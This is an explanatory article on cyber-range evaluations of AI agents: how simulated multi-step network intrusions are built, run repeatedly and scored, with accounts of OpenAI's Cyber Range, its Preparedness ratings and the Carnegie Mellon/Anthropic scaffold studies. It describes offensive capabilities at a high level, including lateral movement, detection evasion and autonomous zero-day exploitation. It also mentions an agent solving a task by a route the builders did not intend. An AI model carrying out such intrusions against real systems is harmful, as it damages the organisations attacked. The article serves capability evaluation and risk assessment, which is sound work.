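# Multi-step cyber-range evaluations of AI agents: how long simulated intrusions are built, run repeatedly and scored

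## What a cyber range tests and how a run is scored

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers on which someone can carry out an intrusion without harming a real organisation. Security teams have long used cyber ranges to train people. AI developers and government institutes have recently begun using them to test AI agents, which are language models that can act on a computer through software tools. The evaluators give an agent an attack goal that takes many dependent steps and record how far it gets by itself.

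A range might imitate a small bakery with nine machines in three groups: the front office, the kitchen, and the owner's private network. The agent starts on the front-desk computer with an ordinary clerk's access rights. It can read the clerk's files and see that three other office machines respond when it contacts them. It can't see the kitchen or the owner's machines, because only one office computer can reach the kitchen and only one kitchen computer can reach the owner's machines. Several machines bring the agent no closer to the owner's machines. The agent succeeds if it submits the random code word at the bottom of a Christmas cake recipe stored on one of the owner's machines. The builders set eight milestones. The first is a correct list of the office machines, the fifth is control of the kitchen computer that can reach the owner's machines, and the eighth is the code word.

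Published ranges follow the same outline on a larger scale. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight of them at Fudan University, and only 43 of the 156 machines inside lie on a path that matters. The two ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* begin, like the bakery, after the intruder already has a first foothold. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023.)

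OpenAI says that in its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an agent in a range must make a plan from an abstract goal, exploit weaknesses like those in real networks, and chain those exploits to reach the objective. Older tests already covered exploitation. Ranges add planning and chaining, which evaluators often call long-horizon planning. The agent must keep its goal, track what it has learned and recover from failures over a long series of dependent actions.

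### From chat questions to networks

The older tests are isolated tasks, which each test one skill. Most are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format from hacking competitions in which the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that a contestant can get the flag only by finding and exploiting a weakness, so having the flag proves that the attack worked. Irregular, a private AI security lab, calls much the same thing "atomic challenges" in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In the bakery, an isolated task would be to open one locked document on one machine. The agent would not have to work out which machine matters or keep anything it found for later.

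AISI has tested models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its cyber tests began with chat-based probing, then moved to CTF challenges and later to simulated attacks of many steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Chat questions can show what a model knows about security, but not whether it can use that knowledge on a machine that returns errors. By late 2024, evaluators were giving models tools and setting them CTF challenges. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the two countries' AI safety institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1, US AISI used 40 challenges from public competitions and UK AISI used 47, some of which it had built itself.

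Two problems then pushed evaluators towards ranges. The first was that a model can score well on separate skills and still fail to carry out an intrusion. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a common pattern in which a model does well on single tasks but fails when it has to put them in sequence or repair errors caused by its own actions. The second was saturation, where the best models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. By spring 2026, AISI's longest isolated tasks were nearly saturated. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that a suite with high pass rates can still confirm a level of skill or detect a decline, but is poor at showing the upper limit of what the strongest models can do.

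Evaluators still use the isolated tasks because they are cheap and numerous, and AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its own. In spring 2026, AISI had only two ranges, which were too few to fit a trend.

### One run, from start to reset

A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one range or task, from a fresh start. Before each run, the evaluators choose a model version and decide whether to leave its safeguards on. The safeguards were off for the tests in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the scores measure what the models can do, not what the public products will allow.

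The evaluators then place the model in a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold that US AISI and UK AISI used shows the loop in a simple form:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model writes a reply.
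3. The scaffold turns the reply into a command, executes it in a sealed-off environment, adds the output to the record and starts again.

During a long run, that record becomes too long for a model to read at once. AISI and Irregular therefore used compaction in their longer tests, in which the scaffold condenses the record so that more of it fits.

The agent also needs an objective, and evaluators differ in how much they tell it. Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of each range task. The first gives the agent only the address of the entry point. The second adds a map of the network. The third also adds details of the weaknesses, so its scores come from a much easier task.

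Evaluators need a limit to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. They usually set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Some cap steps, hours or money instead. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt in 2024, and Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours on a range. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, against 2.5 million for the isolated tasks from which it calculates trends. The limit used to matter less because older models got stuck early and gained little from extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, dates the change to about November 2025, when new models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Success rates since then mean little unless the budget is reported with them.

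For each run, Liu and colleagues' system sets up a separate container for the agent and a separate copy of the target, checks that the machines are ready and gives the agent the entry point. While the agent works, the system logs the agent's exchanges with the model, its actions and the tokens it uses. It also records why the run ended, so evaluators can distinguish an agent's failure from a login or server failure. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of runs and tighter limits on internet access among its new precautions.

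Grading is mostly automatic. The grader checks for evidence such as the code word, or markers on each machine that show how much control the agent gained, rather than relying on the agent's own report. Because an agent can sometimes get this evidence by a shortcut, evaluators may also audit the log to see whether the agent completed the task as intended. The system then wipes and restores the range so that nothing carries over to the next run.

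### Five scores for the same ten runs

Five scores recur in the published evaluations.

- *Full completion* is a run that reaches the range's final objective.
- *Steps completed* is the number of predefined milestones that a run reaches, used as partial credit.
- *Average success rate* is the share of all runs that succeed; for a single attempt, evaluators also call it pass@1.
- *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
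- *Pass^k* is the chance that all of k runs succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts the bakery ten times, with a budget of 20 million tokens per run. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Steps completed (of 8) | Tokens used | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 million | budget ran out |
| 2 | 8 | 9 million | objective reached |
| 3 | 3 | 20 million | budget ran out |
| 4 | 8 | 18 million | objective reached |
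| 5 | 1 | 2 million | model declined to go on |
| 6 | 7 | 20 million | budget ran out |
| 7 | 8 | 6 million | objective reached |
| 8 | 2 | 3 million | model declined to go on |
| 9 | 5 | 20 million | budget ran out |
| 10 | 8 | 14 million | objective reached |

Four of the ten runs reached the recipe, so an evaluator could report that the agent solved the range, that its success rate is 40 per cent, or that the average run completed 5.5 of the 8 steps. An evaluator with money for only run 1 would have reported that the agent failed. The ten runs contain 120 sets of three. Of these, 100 include at least one success, so pass@3 is 83 per cent, and only 4 consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is about 3 per cent. With half the budget, only runs 2 and 7 would have finished in time, and the success rate would drop to 20 per cent. With the full budget, leaving out the two runs in which the model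 declined to continue raises the success rate from 40 to 50 per cent.

Published evaluations score runs differently. OpenAI counts a range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. AISI reports the number of full completions and the average number of steps completed. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 Claude Opus 4.7 runs from their range scores because the model had refused to continue. They also report an average success rate over three attempts as "Pass@3 (Avg.)", although only their "Pass@3 (Max)" is pass@3 in the usual sense.

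The right score depends largely on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. US AISI and UK AISI defended counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded because, on many tasks, a user can easily check whether the agent succeeded and try again if it did not. That seems fair for a file on the attacker's own computer. It is less convincing for a network with active defence, where people or software notice an intrusion as it happens and respond, because every failed attempt may raise an alarm. OpenAI lists consistency among the things an attacker needs for this reason, and because it lets the attacker do damage on a larger scale. Pass@k suits an attacker who can keep trying unobserved. If failed attempts might be detected, repeatability matters more, which is how often the same agent succeeds again on the same range under the same conditions. The average success rate and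 pass^k are better guides to that. With ten runs, all of these figures have wide margins of error.

As Yan notes, grading by final outcome alone is coarse. Runs 5 and 6 both score zero, although one barely started and the other stopped one step short of the recipe. Counting completed steps captures this difference, but steps are rarely equally difficult, and an agent that completes seven of eight may still have the hardest one left.

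### Why the same agent gives different runs

The bakery is the same in runs 3 and 4. Much of the difference between them comes from how a language model produces text. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws according to the model's own probabilities. US AISI and UK AISI tested at 1 because it had given the best performance in simple trials, so two runs could differ from the first command.

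The range itself adds some randomness because program response times vary. In US AISI's tests, commands timed out after 180 seconds, so a good command could fail because a program responded too slowly.

Over a long run these small differences grow. Each new prompt includes the record of earlier steps, so a mistaken conclusion from the second step may still be there at the sixth. Some early choices also rule out later ones. An agent that crashes the only office computer with access to the kitchen has ended its run, and one that uses 15 million tokens on a stock-keeping machine that doesn't help it advance has few left for the owner's machine. Liu and colleagues saw a milder case, in which GPT-5.5 failed to take control of a machine in one run but succeeded in another after choosing a different approach.

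An agent can be good at every step and still fail more often than not. If each of the bakery's eight steps succeeded nine times in ten, and any failure were final, only 43 per cent of runs would reach the recipe. Real agents can often retry, so that figure is too low for them.

### Who runs the tests, and what for

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced US AISI within the standards agency NIST. The two still test models together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has its own range suite, Anthropic has worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks, and Irregular tests models for developers before release.

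Developers use the results to decide how to release a model. The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, is called Critical. OpenAI says one of two ways a model can reach this level is by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, much like the task in a difficult range. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical for a coming model, based on test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published the next month, confirmed that the model had reached that level and described stronger protections against misuse.

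AISI tracks the pace of AI progress to help governments prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, publishes advice for businesses. In early December 2026, shortly after AISI published a new range result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

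## OpenAI's Cyber Range: end-to-end operations and consistency as separate skills

OpenAI tests the cyber abilities of its most capable models before release. From April 2025 to April 2026, part of the evidence came from its own Cyber Range, a set of small simulated networks, or scenarios, each with its own objective.

OpenAI uses the results to help rate a model's cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model is rated High, the level below Critical, if it removes obstacles that now stop attackers from working at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, which are systems configured to resist attack. It could also do so by automating the discovery of useful flaws and the writing of exploits, which are the code or actions that turn a flaw into access.

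### Three skills and three benchmarks

To decide what to test, OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by either of these routes. It found that every incident had required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from goal to completion, and working consistently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, links these skills to three benchmarks.

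| Skill | Benchmark | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional-level CTF challenges | pass@12, from 16 runs of each challenge |
| End-to-end attack automation | Cyber Range | a scenario passes if at least one of 16 runs succeeds |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | pass@1 over 3 runs of each task |

OpenAI does not name the incidents or say how many it studied, so outsiders cannot check whether all of them required all three skills. In 2025, OpenAI still listed the range under finding and exploiting flaws, the same heading as the CTF challenges. By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) listed the range under its own heading, "End-to-end cyber operations".

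OpenAI considers consistency important for cost, as well as for scale and secrecy. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts costs roughly ten times as much per success as one that never fails, a difference that adds up over thousands of targets. Some detection systems also look specifically for large numbers of attempts to find and exploit flaws. For these reasons, OpenAI's December 2025 addendum sets a strict standard, under which even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, rule out the kind of large-scale operation that defines High.

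The benchmark for consistency is much narrower than that idea. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks three times each and reported the share of those 102 runs that succeeded. The agent gets a general description of what to do, but no description of the flaw and no source code. OpenAI's own experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 86.27 per cent, which corresponds to 88 successes. That average could come from a model that fails occasionally on many tasks, or from one that solves 29 tasks every time and almost never solves the other five. An attacker would find these two models reliable in very different ways.

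OpenAI therefore measures consistency on single web applications rather than on the range. It runs each range scenario 16 times, enough for at least a rough success rate, but publishes only whether any run succeeded. A model that reaches the objective in all 16 runs is scored the same as one that reaches it once. Consistency is probably also easier on web tasks, because an early mistake can disrupt fewer later steps than in a long chain across several machines.

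The CTF scoring rule is also generous. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). By the usual formula, a challenge solved in one of the 16 runs scores 75 per cent, because 12 runs drawn at random would include the successful one three times in four. A challenge solved in two runs scores 95 per cent. If "best set" means that OpenAI picks the most favourable 12 runs, one success would be enough for a full score.

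### Two scenarios that no model could solve

OpenAI introduced the range in April 2025, in the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The larger of its two scenarios imitated the network of a small online retailer, with two virtual machines, a server for building software, a web server and a cloud store that held sensitive data. The agent began with a foothold on one machine and had to get the data out of the cloud store. None of the steps was new, and OpenAI expected models to have some success with them separately. The scenario was hard because the agent did not know where the weak points were, had to work against real software and had to find the right order for its actions.

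The builders gave the smaller scenario two machines and planted a simple route to the objective. OpenAI conceded that the scenario was closer to a CTF challenge than to a network exercise, but kept it as an easier test so that a model too weak for the retailer scenario could still show some ability.

OpenAI ran both scenarios at three levels of help. At the first level, the agent got only the goal and a login key. At the second, it also got hints that gave a rough plan, and at the third, it got part of the solution code. OpenAI ran the retailer scenario 30 times at each level and the smaller one 16 times. It scored the unaided and hinted runs by pass@12 and the runs with solution code by pass@1. On the retailer scenario, it tested o3 and o4-mini with and without web browsing, and also tested "helpful-only" versions trained not to refuse.

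No model solved either scenario unaided or with hints. When given part of the solution code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. The same models performed much better on isolated tasks. With 12 attempts at each professional-level CTF challenge and no web browsing, o3 solved 59 per cent and o4-mini 41 per cent.

OpenAI also tracked how many milestones the agents reached, and these partial scores help explain the failures. Without help, the agents did not get far into the retailer's network. With hints that named the important machines and the rough order in which to take them, o3 and o4-mini got much further, but they got stuck when they had to take control of the web server. The lack of a plan therefore explains much of the early failure, but not all of it, because models given a plan still lacked a working exploit. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every tracked milestone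 without help but still failed at the final exploit. OpenAI calls the milestone counts a rough measure, partly because they leave out some necessary steps that its software could not detect.

### From two scenarios to fifteen

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had begun building harder tests. The range had five scenarios by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI expanded and reorganised the range in November and added two more scenarios in December, bringing the total to eleven. The range had fifteen by March 2026, when the GPT-5.4 Thinking card was published.

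Most of the eleven scenarios from December combine moving between machines with gaining higher privileges or collecting data. One includes deliberate distractions. The four scenarios added later test analysing a program to take over a server, impersonating a trusted service, getting past network restrictions, and avoiding detection. In the detection scenario, an agent that sets off too many defences at once is temporarily locked out.

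The table shows how many scenarios each model passed, with 16 runs per scenario. OpenAI does not report a token budget, a time limit or a safeguard setting for these runs, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other evaluators.

| Model | Eleven scenarios from December 2025 | Four later scenarios | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | not reported | not reported |
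| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | not reported | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 11 (73%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 14 (93%) |

In the 47 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, missing results count as failures. OpenAI shows a dash instead of a result for this model on the four later scenarios, and 47 per cent is 7 passes out of all 15. On the eleven scenarios with results, the model's pass rate is 64 per cent, the figure OpenAI published in December.

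The change in the range also makes it misleading to compare combined rates from different cards. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight scenarios in both December 2025 and March 2026, but its rate fell from 73 per cent to 53 per cent because the total had grown from eleven scenarios to fifteen. GPT-5.4 Thinking also scored 73 per cent, but on the larger and harder set.

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex's 80 per cent, and OpenAI called the lower score "a step down". The whole gap comes from the scenario about network restrictions. The two models passed and failed the same scenarios among the older eleven. Because a single success in 16 runs counts as a pass, a gap of one scenario is weak evidence that either model is better.

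The results are stranger on another scenario, in which the agent has to obtain and reuse login credentials. GPT-5.2-Codex passed it, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. OpenAI had noted in December that GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve this scenario, and that it used a path the builders had not planned. Finding such a path takes real skill, but the scenario may then have tested something other than what its builders intended, and a later model that looked for the planted route and failed is not necessarily weaker.

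The December results also weakly suggest that the range and the isolated tasks measure different things. GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best model so far on professional CTF challenges, and it did slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench. OpenAI partly credits compaction, which should also help on a range. But GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the eleven range scenarios, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine. The evidence is weak because the gap is again only one scenario.

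### How the scores lead to a High rating

OpenAI sets a minimum result, called a canary threshold, for each benchmark. It does not rate a model High if the model misses any of these thresholds. If a model meets them all, OpenAI can no longer rule out High and treats the model as High as a precaution. It rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High on this basis, though it said it could not be certain the model had the capabilities in question. The threshold for the range was therefore no higher than 73 per cent, the model's score.

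In December 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed GPT-5.2-Codex's results with the company's leadership and concluded that the model was stronger than its predecessors but not consistent enough for a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI also described the model's performance on CVE-Bench as strong but short of the sustained consistency that High requires. It therefore relied on a benchmark of simple web flaws, rather than the range, to argue about whether the model could sustain an operation. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

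OpenAI describes excellent results on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because each benchmark leaves out something real attackers face. CTF challenges follow scripted attack paths. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, where flaws matter less to real operations than flaws in operating systems. The range is more realistic than a CTF challenge, but OpenAI says the range's targets are not hardened and there are no defences or monitoring that might interrupt an intruder. Its networks also contain fewer irrelevant details than a network that has been in use for years, which makes the best path easier to find.

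A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one. A model that cannot cross a tidy, unmonitored network is unlikely to cross a messy one with a security team, but success on the tidy network doesn't show whether it could cross the messy one. Given that uncertainty, OpenAI applies the protections for High anyway. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these included real-time monitoring of the model's cyber-related output and a programme that gives more access to security professionals who verify their identity.

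A poor score is evidence of weak ability only if the evaluators got the best out of the model. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more. Without a published budget for the range, readers cannot tell how many failures a larger budget would have turned into passes.

### Fourteen passes and still below Critical

OpenAI ran the same fifteen scenarios for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, again 16 times each. The model passed all but the impersonation scenario, which no OpenAI model has passed, and was the first to pass the detection scenario. OpenAI credits the higher rate to the model's persistence at exploitation. Persistence differs from consistency, though. An agent that keeps trying until something works can do well on a range where failed attempts mostly have no consequences, but the same habit could get it detected on a defended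 network.

Even so, OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 below Critical. A model can reach that level either by carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets or by finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and building working exploits for them without human intervention. The zero-days must include flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems.

OpenAI's range could not settle whether a model met the end-to-end condition, because its targets are not hardened and its scenarios rely on weaknesses that are common in real networks. OpenAI relied instead on a new evaluation called VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 searched for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in campaigns that lasted several days. The model found credible leads but never produced a complete working exploit. According to OpenAI, it searched widely enough but lacked judgement about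 which leads to pursue further and how to develop them.

OpenAI then argued that GPT-5.5 could not carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets because the model's ability to find and exploit new flaws was limited. This reasoning is questionable because such attacks may not always need a new exploit. An intruder might also get far by combining known weaknesses in a new way, which is much closer to what a range tests. A range with hardened machines and active defence would have given more direct evidence.

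### The range drops out

OpenAI left the Cyber Range out of its next card, which covers the three GPT-5.6 models, and the cybersecurity section does not explain why. Only one scenario was still unsolved, so the range could hardly have distinguished GPT-5.5 from a stronger model.

For the High threshold, OpenAI kept CVE-Bench and added a harder CTF set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored 96.7 per cent on the new set, so it was saturated the first time OpenAI reported it. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI again used VulnLMP. Sol wasted less effort on dead ends than GPT-5.5 but still produced no complete exploit.

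OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, including the smaller Terra and Luna, without a Cyber Range score for any of them. The results from simulated corporate networks in that card came from AISI, which tested only Sol and used its own ranges. OpenAI continued to apply the High threshold after dropping the benchmark it had chosen to represent one of the three skills.

### What led to the Critical rating

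OpenAI first warned in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that it now believed the model met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

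Nearly all the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, in which a model must build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component. It had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earned full credit. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly remembered answers from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

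OpenAI then built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI notes that these results apply to Daybreak Blue, a restricted form of access meant for defensive security work, not to the default product. In another internal test on 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI runs, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one.

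The more direct evidence came from laboratory tests on real, hardened software. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold at the highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It received an objective, the target's source code and ordinary research tools.

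Astra had a working chain of exploits against a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its work to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to go from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

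GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both stopped short of a complete exploit on targets of this kind, so the change is large, but it rests on a few cases. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, whereas OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system and does not say how many attempts either took. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating therefore involves some judgement about how far these successes would carry over to other systems.

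None of OpenAI's own tests for the rating required Astra to cross a network of several machines, and none was used to measure consistency. OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and the CTF set as saturated. Its definition of Critical required neither kind of evidence, because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. OpenAI's plain-language account of the rating describes the condition about zero-days. The later evidence on whether Astra can attack an entire hardened network comes from AISI's Zero Energy range.

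## Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic's simulated networks: how much of a result belongs to the scaffold

OpenAI warned that a different scaffold could have raised its range scores. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, with help from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measured how large such an effect can be. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same simulated networks with and without a support layer that translated their high-level decisions into actions. The models mostly failed when they worked directly and did far better with the support layer.

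Lucas works at Anthropic, and the company gave the project technical advice and model credits, according to a Business Wire press release. Anthropic therefore helped develop the ranges on which it later tested its own models.

### Ten networks, then forty

The team first posted the paper in January 2025 and has since revised it heavily. An earlier version had ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. The best known imitates the network of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company whose 2017 data breach was one of the costliest in history. The researchers copied its layout, services and weaknesses from a public report on the breach. The agent has to take data from 48 databases. In another network, based on the attack on the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline, the agent has to reach 15 devices that control physical equipment. The rest use common office layouts or simple shapes such as a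 chain or a star.

The latest version has forty networks of 22 to 50 machines each, and an algorithm generated thirty of the layouts. In ten networks the agent must take data, and in the other thirty it must gain full control of certain machines. Each network has between 2 and 48 of these targets, which the researchers call critical assets. Every weakness is publicly known, and nobody defends the networks.

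The researchers ran each agent five times per network, for up to 75 minutes a run, and calculated three measures:

- *Success* means that the agent obtained at least one critical asset in at least one of the five runs.
- *Reliability* is the number of runs, out of five, in which it obtained at least one.
- *Total acquisition* is the share of the network's assets that it obtained over all five runs combined.

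Success is a lenient form of pass@5. An agent succeeds if it takes data from at least one of the 48 Equifax databases in at least one of five runs. Singer and colleagues chose this rule because organisations use a similar one to judge the human teams they hire to test their security. Total acquisition can also overstate an agent's performance. If one run takes the first five of ten databases and another takes the last five, the score is 100 per cent, although each run took only half.

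The earlier version used a stricter rule that required every asset for a full success and counted anything less as partial, so its success counts are not comparable with those in the latest version.

### The same model on 3 networks or 37

For the earlier version, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of the ten networks. None of the three fully succeeded on any network when working directly. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking had the best result, taking 11 of 25 files on one chain network. The team could not test OpenAI's o-series models because safeguards in the public service blocked the attacks.

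With the support layer, models obtained every asset on five of the ten networks and some assets on four more. Anthropic reported the same split in a June 2025 post about tests of six models.

In the latest version, Singer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on all forty networks, comparing the support layer with the best existing set-up, in which the model writes its own commands.

| Result for Sonnet 4, five runs per network | Working directly | With the support layer |
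|---|---|---|
| Obtained an asset in at least one run | 3 of 40 networks | 37 of 40 |
| Obtained an asset in all five runs | 0 | 28 |
| Obtained at least half the assets over five runs | 0 | 21 |
| Obtained every asset over five runs | 0 | 9 |

The model, networks, time limit and number of runs were the same in both columns, so the gap between 3 and 37 comes from the scaffold. Depending on the measure chosen, the runs in the right-hand column could support a claim that Sonnet 4 beat 37 networks or that it beat 9.

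The scaffold mattered more than the size of the model. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 working directly got a single file, while Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, got the data from every database with the support layer. Other scaffolds did not help. One, a published assistant that breaks a security task into smaller ones and suggests steps for a person to carry out, obtained nothing with GPT-4o in three runs on each of the original ten networks.

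Part of the layer's advantage may be specific to these networks. Anthropic acknowledged in its June post that the team had built some of the tooling with the test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would have to add new tools to threaten real networks.

Singer and colleagues tested only one model on all forty networks because of the cost. A run could cost up to $15, and they calculated that testing nine systems with ten models on every network would cost $270,000 and take 937 days.

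### Could the models plan all along?

One reading of these results is that the models already planned well enough and lacked only the technical skill to carry out their plans. Anthropic favoured this reading in a 2026 comparison. Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed the Equifax simulation with the support layer, but without it gave up before finding its targets. Anthropic concluded that the model could reason strategically when something else handled the details, but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself.

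Singer and colleagues found something similar when they had Sonnet 3.5 carry out the actions as well as choose them. It failed on all three networks. When it carried out only one kind of action and the support layer handled the rest, it could succeed on all three, depending on the kind of action.

The logs of models working directly suggest the opposite. In the networks that the researchers analysed, 47 to 90 per cent of the tasks the models tried were irrelevant to the objective, and the models carried out 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks incorrectly. The irrelevant tasks look much more like a result of bad planning than of a lack of technical skill. The models may also have lost track of their plans as the record of each run grew. In one run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text, including more than 30,000 characters of file locations from a single command.

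The support layer probably made planning easier too, because a model that makes only high-level decisions has fewer decisions to make. Even with this support, some models took one asset and stopped while other assets were still within reach. The support helped a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better execution and how much from easier planning. Whether planning is a separate ability at all is still disputed.

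### Later Claude models with ordinary tools

In the earlier version of the paper, Singer and colleagues predicted that new model releases would not fundamentally change the results for models working directly. Anthropic had evidence against this by September 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers tests on nine of the Carnegie Mellon ranges, in which the models had no support layer, only a command line on a machine with standard security software. Anthropic ran each model five times per range and used the same three measures, but its account of these tests gives no token budget.

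On four of the nine ranges, at least one Claude model obtained an asset, and no model obtained any on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure and consistently outperformed Sonnet 4. It obtained assets on 30-machine networks where no earlier Claude model had succeeded.

Anthropic saw those five failures as a critical gap in the model's ability to run an operation mostly by itself, and said the gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. But it concluded that specialised scaffolds become less necessary as models improve. Failing a range is weaker evidence of safety if the model failed only because it lacked a scaffold, since an attacker could build one or the next model might not need it.

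In Anthropic's 2026 comparison, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs of the Equifax simulation with ordinary tools. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The model also immediately recognised the well-documented flaw behind the original breach and reproduced a known way to exploit it, so it might do worse on a network whose weaknesses are less well known.

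### Anthropic moves to other tests

In November, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, reported cyber results on a small set of CTF challenges that each involve several machines, but not on the Carnegie Mellon ranges. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one of these challenges without assistance. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all five, according to its *System Card* (2026). Both models had standard tools, and Anthropic saw no sign that refusals lowered their scores.

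Even apart from the change of network, these results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Anthropic scored the new challenges by pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 96 per cent chance of passing with 30 attempts, but only a 41 per cent chance with five. Anthropic notes that success after many attempts may not directly help a novice who needs the model to do everything alone.

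In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed five in-house cyber evaluations, none of them the Carnegie Mellon ranges. The card's range results came from AISI. Anthropic had therefore stopped reporting the Carnegie Mellon ranges for its main models within a year of the Sonnet 4.5 tests, and readers cannot use these cards to compare models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5 on the same range with the same tools.

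### Model, scaffold and budget

Giving only one model the support layer can distort a comparison in either direction. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 networks with the layer, and Sonnet 4.5 made progress on 4 of 9 without it, so these two results alone would make the newer model look much worse. If an evaluator had instead tested Sonnet 3.5 with ordinary tools and a later model with the support layer, the improvement would have looked like a large gain in planning ability, even if the later model planned no better.

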